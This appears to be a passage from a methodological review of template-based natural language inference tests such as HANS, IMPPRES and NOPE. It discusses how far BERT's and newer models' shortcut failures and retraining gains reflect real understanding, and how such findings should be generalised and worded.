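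Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented the syntax of most of these constructions but had not learned to use it for inference, and that it may lack knowledge of passives. The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses support the first conclusion, since the added pairs covered only subject-object swaps.

But all the added pairs have high word overlap and the label non-entailment, so BERT could also have become more reluctant to answer entailment whenever the words overlap. Signal detection measures suggest this reluctance explains much of the gain. Across the whole overlap group, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on non-entailed items but fell from 96% to 77% on entailed ones. Sensitivity rose only from 1.17 to 1.35, while the criterion moved from −1.17 to −0.06. With the old sensitivity and a neutral criterion, average accuracy would have been about 72%, compared with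 62% before retraining and 75% after. These figures are pooled, so sensitivity may have risen more on some templates.

The passive results suggest a more specific shortcut. After training on swaps, BERT answered "entailment" on 67% of the passives where that was correct and 87% of those where it was wrong. Accepting a hypothesis only if it starts with the same noun as the premise would shift the answers this way. For the premise "The senators were helped by the managers", the wrong hypothesis, "The senators helped the managers", starts with the same noun, while the right one starts with "the managers". The first noun changes in the published examples of the other four non-entailed templates, and BERT improved greatly on all four.

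Min and colleagues did not test this rule, and it can't explain all the results. The first noun also changes between "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted", but BERT's accuracy on that template rose only from 12% to 23%. Still, the rule could explain the passive results without assuming that BERT lacks knowledge of passives.

Adding examples with both labels may reduce this problem. Retraining on 405 pairs that mixed swaps and passives, some of them entailed, gave 64% accuracy on non-entailed overlap items and 92% on entailed ones. The average is 78%, compared with 74% for the same number of swaps alone.

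### Why a new shortcut can be easier to learn

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) studied this problem in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* using sequences of ten numbers, where they could control every cue. In one version, the correct label is 1 if two neighbouring numbers are the same, and 0 otherwise. In the initial 200,000 training examples, the number 2 appears whenever the label is 1 and never when it is 0, so a model can ignore duplicates and look for a 2.

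They then added two kinds of counterexample in varying amounts and trained 1,191 small networks. The first kind has a 2 but no duplicate, much like sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. The second has a duplicate but no 2, like entailment without word overlap. Across all their tasks, adding more of the first kind taught the networks not to rely on the 2, but did not significantly affect whether they recognised the intended feature when the 2 was missing.

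Adding small amounts of the second kind of counterexample, up to about 1% of the training data, often led to a different mistake. The networks seemed to switch from the rule "no 2 means 0" to "no 2 means 1", which still depends only on the 2. Larger amounts helped them use the intended feature, but helped less when that feature was hard to detect. Templates can easily produce the first kind of counterexample, but people usually have to write examples of entailment without shared words.

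The networks had no pretraining, and MNLI already contains many entailed pairs without complete overlap, so the percentages don't apply to BERT. But the experiments show that a model can improve on the targeted items without learning the intended rule.

### Whether the training data could have settled the answer

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) define when a test is fair. They treat an inference as a tree of steps, in which each step combines the results of the steps below it. A test is fair if the training data show every step with every input it can receive. A simple learner that knows the tree and memorises the result of each step can then solve combinations it has never seen.

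Their smallest example uses formulas such as T ⇒ ¬F, where T is true and F is false. The operator ¬ reverses a value and ε leaves it unchanged. The arrow gives F only when its left side is T and its right side is F. There are eight such formulas, and four are enough for training:

| Training formula | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F gives F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T gives T |
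| F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F gives T |
| F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T gives T |

For the unseen formula T ⇒ ¬T, the third row gives ¬T = F, and the first row then gives T ⇒ F = F. Without the third row, nothing in the data would show what ¬ does to T, so a wrong answer would not be evidence of a weakness in the model.

Geiger and colleagues built an NLI set that meets this condition, using artificial words, quantifiers and negation. They also trained the models on the correct results of the intermediate steps. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, while two networks designed to combine premise and hypothesis along the tree scored 80% and 90%. The data were sufficient, so the low scores reflect limitations of the networks. But the condition is only a minimum, because a standard network must learn the tree that the simple learner already has.

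MNLI doesn't label the steps of an inference, so nobody can check the condition exactly for a model trained only on that dataset. But MNLI contains very few exceptions to the word-overlap rule. The verbs in HANS are common enough in MNLI to be familiar, but knowing the verbs doesn't teach a model how swapping subject and object affects the label. ESIM had no BERT-style pretraining, so its failure on swaps is better evidence of a gap in MNLI than of a limit in the network. Its 100% accuracy after retraining is consistent with that.

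The experiments with only one version of the passive were unfair by Geiger and colleagues' standard, because the added examples fit the rule "passives are never entailed" as well as they fit the correct rule, although a person who knows English would still have passed. But BERT had also learned from books and Wikipedia, so whether the test is fair depends on how much that pretraining should count as preparation for it.

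A general language model is trained on so much English that it has almost certainly seen enough swaps and passives. Missing data is therefore a less convincing explanation for its failures, although companies rarely publish enough about their training data to check. Part of the fairness condition then applies to the prompt, which must specify whether the two sentences describe the same event and whether the strict or the conversational meaning counts. Examples in the prompt can act as a mild form of inoculation. Madaan and colleagues saw a gain on HANS from a single example, which resembles the first outcome, though the example may mainly have taught the answer format.

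### What success after retraining does not prove

A high score after retraining shows that a model can learn to label items like those it was trained on. It doesn't prove that the model learned the intended inference, or that missing data was the only cause of the original failure.

Chen and Gao retrained a RoBERTa model on the 36 phenomena in their CURRICULUM benchmark, with up to 1,000 examples per label. It reached high accuracy on 23 of them (about 64%). But a model that saw only the hypothesis also did well on 12 phenomena, so about half of the successes may not have required any inference.

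They also divided each dataset into easy and hard items, according to how much a model could learn from each item. The retrained model did well both from easy to hard and from hard to easy on only 8 phenomena. On relational knowledge, it scored 98% when trained and tested on hard items, but 38% when trained on easy items and tested on hard ones. This test is demanding because cues learned from the easy items may mislead the model on the hard ones. A model can still pass it, since this one scored 99% on conditionals and comparatives in every combination. Luo and colleagues' retrained models also give reason for caution, since they scored nearly 100% on Simple Pair while some got worse on randomly paired sentences.

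The original cause is harder to find. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) reports that accuracy on non-entailed HANS items dropped as soon as fine-tuning on MNLI began and did not recover with more training. This suggests that fine-tuning itself causes the shortcut. But a model can score well above zero on those items by guessing, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the model could solve them before fine-tuning. In the 2025 experiments by Min and colleagues, supplying the missing structure as a graph of who did what to whom did not improve BERT's HANS score.

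The same question arises in recent studies of language models on other tasks. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that tuning a model on some logical rules improved its performance on unseen rules with the same components, a result that surface cues can't easily explain. Tuning may have taught the model new concepts or made it use concepts it already had. The paper favours the second explanation, because the model did well before tuning and, even after tuning, stayed near chance on some rules that people learn.

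*Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) fine-tuned language agents on generated tasks and tested them on new combinations of templates. One pattern of errors was consistent with a shortcut, but according to the paper, behaviour alone can't identify what a model has learned internally. Nor does the paper treat the loss of a behaviour after fine-tuning as proof that the model has lost the underlying rule. By the same reasoning, BERT's fall from 100% to 0% on entailed passives shows that it changed how it labels them, but not that it lost any knowledge of passives.

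## How far a template result applies to ordinary text

Suppose a model mislabels 90% of the items in a template class of passives, and someone concludes that it will misread passives in everyday use. That follows only if four things are true:

1. Other passives would give a similar result, so the template represents the construction.
2. Passives occur in the text people give the model, and the right answer depends on them.
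3. Nothing else in that text leads the model to the right answer anyway.
4. The tested model resembles the one people use.

If all four hold, we can estimate the damage by multiplying three shares:

share of inputs the model gets wrong because of the construction = f × u × r

Here f is the share of inputs whose label depends on the construction, u is the share of those inputs with no other helpful cue, and r is the error rate. With made-up values of 2%, 15% and 90%, f × u × r is 0.27%, or 270 wrong answers in 100,000. A template test measures only r, and only on the template's own sentences.

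### Whether the template represents the construction

A template's result can depend on its wording even when the template generates a huge number of items. One NLI set for measuring gender stereotypes has about two million items from a single template. It pairs premises like "The doctor bought a bagel" with hypotheses like "The man bought a bagel", and the correct label is always neutral. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) compared how often a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI answered neutral for female and male words. With the original wording, the share of neutral answers was 11.4 percentage points lower for female words. When they put both sentences in the passive, it was 17.5 points higher. The set is too large for sampling error to explain the reversal.

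Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, changed the same set by negating the verb in both sentences ("did not buy"). One older model's score fell from 41.64 to 13.40, and it changed places with RoBERTa in the ranking. They call this a drop in bias, but they define the score as the percentage of neutral answers, so a lower score should mean more bias. They also drew 100 random samples, each containing a tenth of the occupation list. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their order depended on the sample. Both studies are about stereotypes, but the share of neutral answers on an all-neutral set is the same as accuracy, so any error rate from a single template has the same weakness.

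A different limitation of large template suites is that some phenomena don't fit a fixed pattern. When Tarunesh and colleagues built LoNLI, they dropped some of these and used outside resources for others. The average score on the suite therefore reflects the parts of language that suit templates.

Template sentences are also short and lack context, which may change how people read them. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, found that people were more cautious about unstated inferences in short, factual sentences than in socially rich ones. The evidence is limited, since the study used 15 sentences of each kind and different groups judged them. But if the effect is real, a label that annotators confirm for a template sentence may not hold for the same inference in a story.

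One compromise is to fill templates with real phrases. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021), a study of machine translation, searched 100,000 English sentences for frequent complex phrase structures. It chose eight and inserted real phrases with those structures into fixed sentence frames. The designer still controls the frame, but the sentences vary more in structure and length.

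### Whether ordinary text offers other clues

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) asks whether rarity in web text explains why models master some grammatical phenomena and score below chance on others. Because it is hard to count how often a construction occurs, the study instead adds sentences with the construction to 1% of the training text. Counts from MNLI are a poor substitute for counts from ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues suspect that exceptions to the word-overlap rule are rare in any NLI set written by crowd workers, whatever the genre, so these exceptions may be more common in other text.

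Even when a construction is common, a model may not need its grammar to work out the meaning. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) showed 484 people the subject, verb and object of real clauses in scrambled order, without grammatical endings. People correctly identified the subject, such as "dog" given "chew", "bone" and "dog", about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian, and a neural network reached a median of 87% across 30 languages. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is necessary in at most 10–15% of such clauses.

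That limit may be too low for isolated clauses, because some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If people guessed whenever the words gave no clue, 89% accuracy would mean that they could tell the answer from the words in 78% of the clauses and guessed on the other 22%. In real text, though, readers also have the surrounding sentences, and many clauses contain pronouns such as "he" and "him" that reveal the roles.

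HANS deliberately uses clauses whose subject and object could plausibly be swapped. A doctor might visit or thank a lawyer, or the reverse, so only grammar shows who did what. A model that fails every subject-object swap in HANS could still get the roles right in most ordinary clauses. It would be most likely to fail on descriptions of people interacting, where the roles are often reversible, as Mahowald and colleagues note.

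### Template and natural items for the same construction

The closest comparison in NLI concerns presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. "The dog stopped barking" and "The dog didn't stop barking" both suggest that the dog had been barking. IMPPRES tests such inferences with templates. For *NOPE* (Parrish, Schuster and colleagues, 2021), linguists collected 1,279 real passages with ten kinds of presupposition, wrote a version of each with negation added or removed, and had five people judge every inference. They ran the same fine-tuned models, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on both IMPPRES and NOPE.

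| Construction | Better results on | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions ("knows why she left") | Templates | In some natural passages the context cancels the presupposition, which never happens in the templates |
| "Both" and "all three" | Natural sentences, by a wide margin | The template hypotheses contain "exactly", and the models then usually answer neutral |
| Changes of state ("got a job") | Natural sentences | Some template labels are wrong |
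| Clefts ("It was the cat that…") | Templates, slightly | Possibly noise in the human labels |

Template scores overestimated the models' performance on one construction and underestimated it on others, so no single correction would convert them into scores on natural text. The very low score on "both" seems to have come from the word "exactly", though it could easily have been misreported as an inability to understand "both". Without human judgements, we can't tell whether neutral was the wrong answer.

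The natural passages also exposed a failure that the templates could not. RoBERTa was right on 89% of the negated sentences where a presupposition survived negation. Where negation removed the inference, it was right on only 33%, and DeBERTa on 32%. Subtle context can't explain all of these errors, because many of the items contain verbs like "say", and if officials don't say a case is unique, it clearly no longer follows that it is.

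Neither IMPPRES nor NOPE is a perfect standard. *PROPRES* (2023) points out that IMPPRES's presupposition items had no human evaluation, and that NOPE covers negation but no other context that can cancel an inference. NOPE's labels are also noisier than MNLI's: all five annotators agreed on 39% of items in NOPE and 58% in MNLI.

Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) found larger differences on another task, recalling facts. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, they tested 16 models on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same facts, some made from templates and others taken from Wikipedia. On one dataset, BERT-large filled in 30% of the template blanks correctly and 72% of the natural ones. The averages for all the models were 11% and 21%. On another dataset, RoBERTa-base ranked seventh with templates and twelfth with natural text. The models also repeated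 the same answer more often across template items, so the format may partly explain uniform predictions.

The natural sentences often contain details such as a person's nationality or profession, so this is a clear case of other cues helping a model. But BERT may also have memorized some of the sentences, because its training text included Wikipedia.

### Old failures and newer models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that researchers often make current systems sound less capable than they are. His main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to passages in SQuAD, a reading test. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages. Papers from 2020 and later still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

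The same thing happens less noticeably when researchers study old models. Bowman sampled ten analyses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half covered only BERT. On one small test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%, so the choice of model could reverse the conclusion. Template research still has this problem: the most detailed HANS scores published in 2026 are for BERT.

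Bowman also objects to citing low scores on adversarial sets without explaining how the sets were made. Some papers used ANLI results to claim that language models ignore negation, although ANLI's test items were chosen because a model got them wrong. Template sets are less open to this objection, because designers don't normally select items by a model's errors. Readers should still know that designers choose sentences on which a suspected shortcut fails.

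He argues that understating systems' abilities can cause practical problems. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to believe researchers who say it doesn't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Understating abilities also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems.

Bowman also points out that developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next, but not failures. An old model's failures are therefore a poorer guide to a new model than its successes are. A newer model may still have a particular failure, but with a template set this is easy to check, because anyone can run the same items on the new model.

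### Why a rare failure can still matter

Even an error on only 0.27% of inputs would occur 2,700 times a day in a system that handles a million inputs daily. These errors would cluster in certain kinds of text, such as witness statements and contracts, which are full of people who could each have hit, paid or sued the other. Confusing who did what to whom is a serious mistake in such documents.

A failure with a known trigger is also easier to manage than the same number of scattered errors. If a model confuses roles in passives, its users can search for passives with two human participants and have a person check them. If they know only that the model is 99.7% accurate overall, they can't tell which sentences to check.

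Natural counterexamples exist in MNLI, where people who were not trying to fool a model wrote exceptions to the word-overlap rule, and in NOPE, whose passages come from published and spoken English. The most useful follow-up to a template failure is therefore to search ordinary text for the construction and have people label the examples. Counting the examples shows how common the construction is, and testing the model on them shows whether the template was representative and whether other cues help.

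### When a good score misleads

The opposite mistake is to trust a good score from a model that has learned the test's patterns. Jeretič and colleagues warn that generated data contain simple regularities that a model can exploit. They intended IMPPRES only for evaluation, but nobody can enforce that once a set is public. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) shows how strongly a model can rely on such patterns. It fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on template sentences in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. Performance fell by 0.41 on average when a pattern appeared with a different subject area.

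Searching the training data for the test items, as Madaan and colleagues did for HANS, doesn't rule out that a model trained on sentences from the same templates, because a search for exact word sequences would miss new sentences made from them. Designers can instead change parts of the test.

| Check | What changes | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh word lists | The words in the slots | The model memorised items or relies on particular words |
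| Held-out templates | The sentence pattern, but not the construction | The model learned the published patterns |
| Regenerated set | All the items, made again by the same written procedure | The model memorised the original items |

The new items may also be harder. To check, the designer can give both versions to a model that finished training before the original set came out. If that model's score drops as much, the new items are probably harder. Held-out templates are the most demanding check, and they exposed BERT's failure on passives after retraining. They only work while they stay private.

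In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) made variants of SNLI and MNLI items, at least 20 per item, by replacing a word that occurs in both premise and hypothesis with another that fits the context and keeps the label the same. In hand checks of the final method, 91% to 100% of the variants were good. Fine-tuned models and two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, had about the same average accuracy on the variants as on the originals, which is evidence that they had not merely memorised the original wording.

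Zgreabăn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models generalise poorly. They counted an item as correct only if the model got a minimum share of its variants right, and most models fell below their original accuracy once that minimum passed about 50%. This is weaker evidence of poor generalisation than it seems. If every item counts equally, the stricter accuracy averaged over all possible minimums equals the ordinary accuracy on the variants. So if ordinary accuracy hasn't changed, any inconsistent model must score above it at low minimums and below it at high ones. The size of the fall is more informative than where it begins. On items they had originally got right, the models were also right on 97% of the variants, which suggests that most of their correct answers were stable.

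### How to word a finding

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was built to trick it or a similar model. A template result also needs the template, the word lists, the number of items and the error rate. For the HANS passives, a careful version would be:

In each of 100 fine-tuning runs on MNLI, BERT-base wrongly predicted entailment for at least 96% of 1,000 pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". All the pairs come from one template, which targets the word-overlap shortcut and uses nouns for people and verbs that allow either person to be the subject. BERT dates from 2018, and much stronger models now exist.

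Schlegel and colleagues distinguish an architecture (the network's design) from a model (that design trained on particular data). A test without its own training set supports conclusions only about the trained model. "BERT can't understand passives" is too broad, because the same network scored 100% on the non-entailed overlap items after training on similar ones. "Language models can't understand passives" is even broader, since it includes models that nobody tested.

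Broader claims need broader evidence, whether a model does badly or well. To attribute a failure to a construction rather than to one template, a designer needs consistent results from several templates with different verbs and wordings. A claim about ordinary text also needs natural examples. GPT-4o labelled 82% of HANS correctly in 2025 without examples in the prompt, but showing that it no longer relies on word overlap would require scores for each template and a test on patterns that the model could not have seen.
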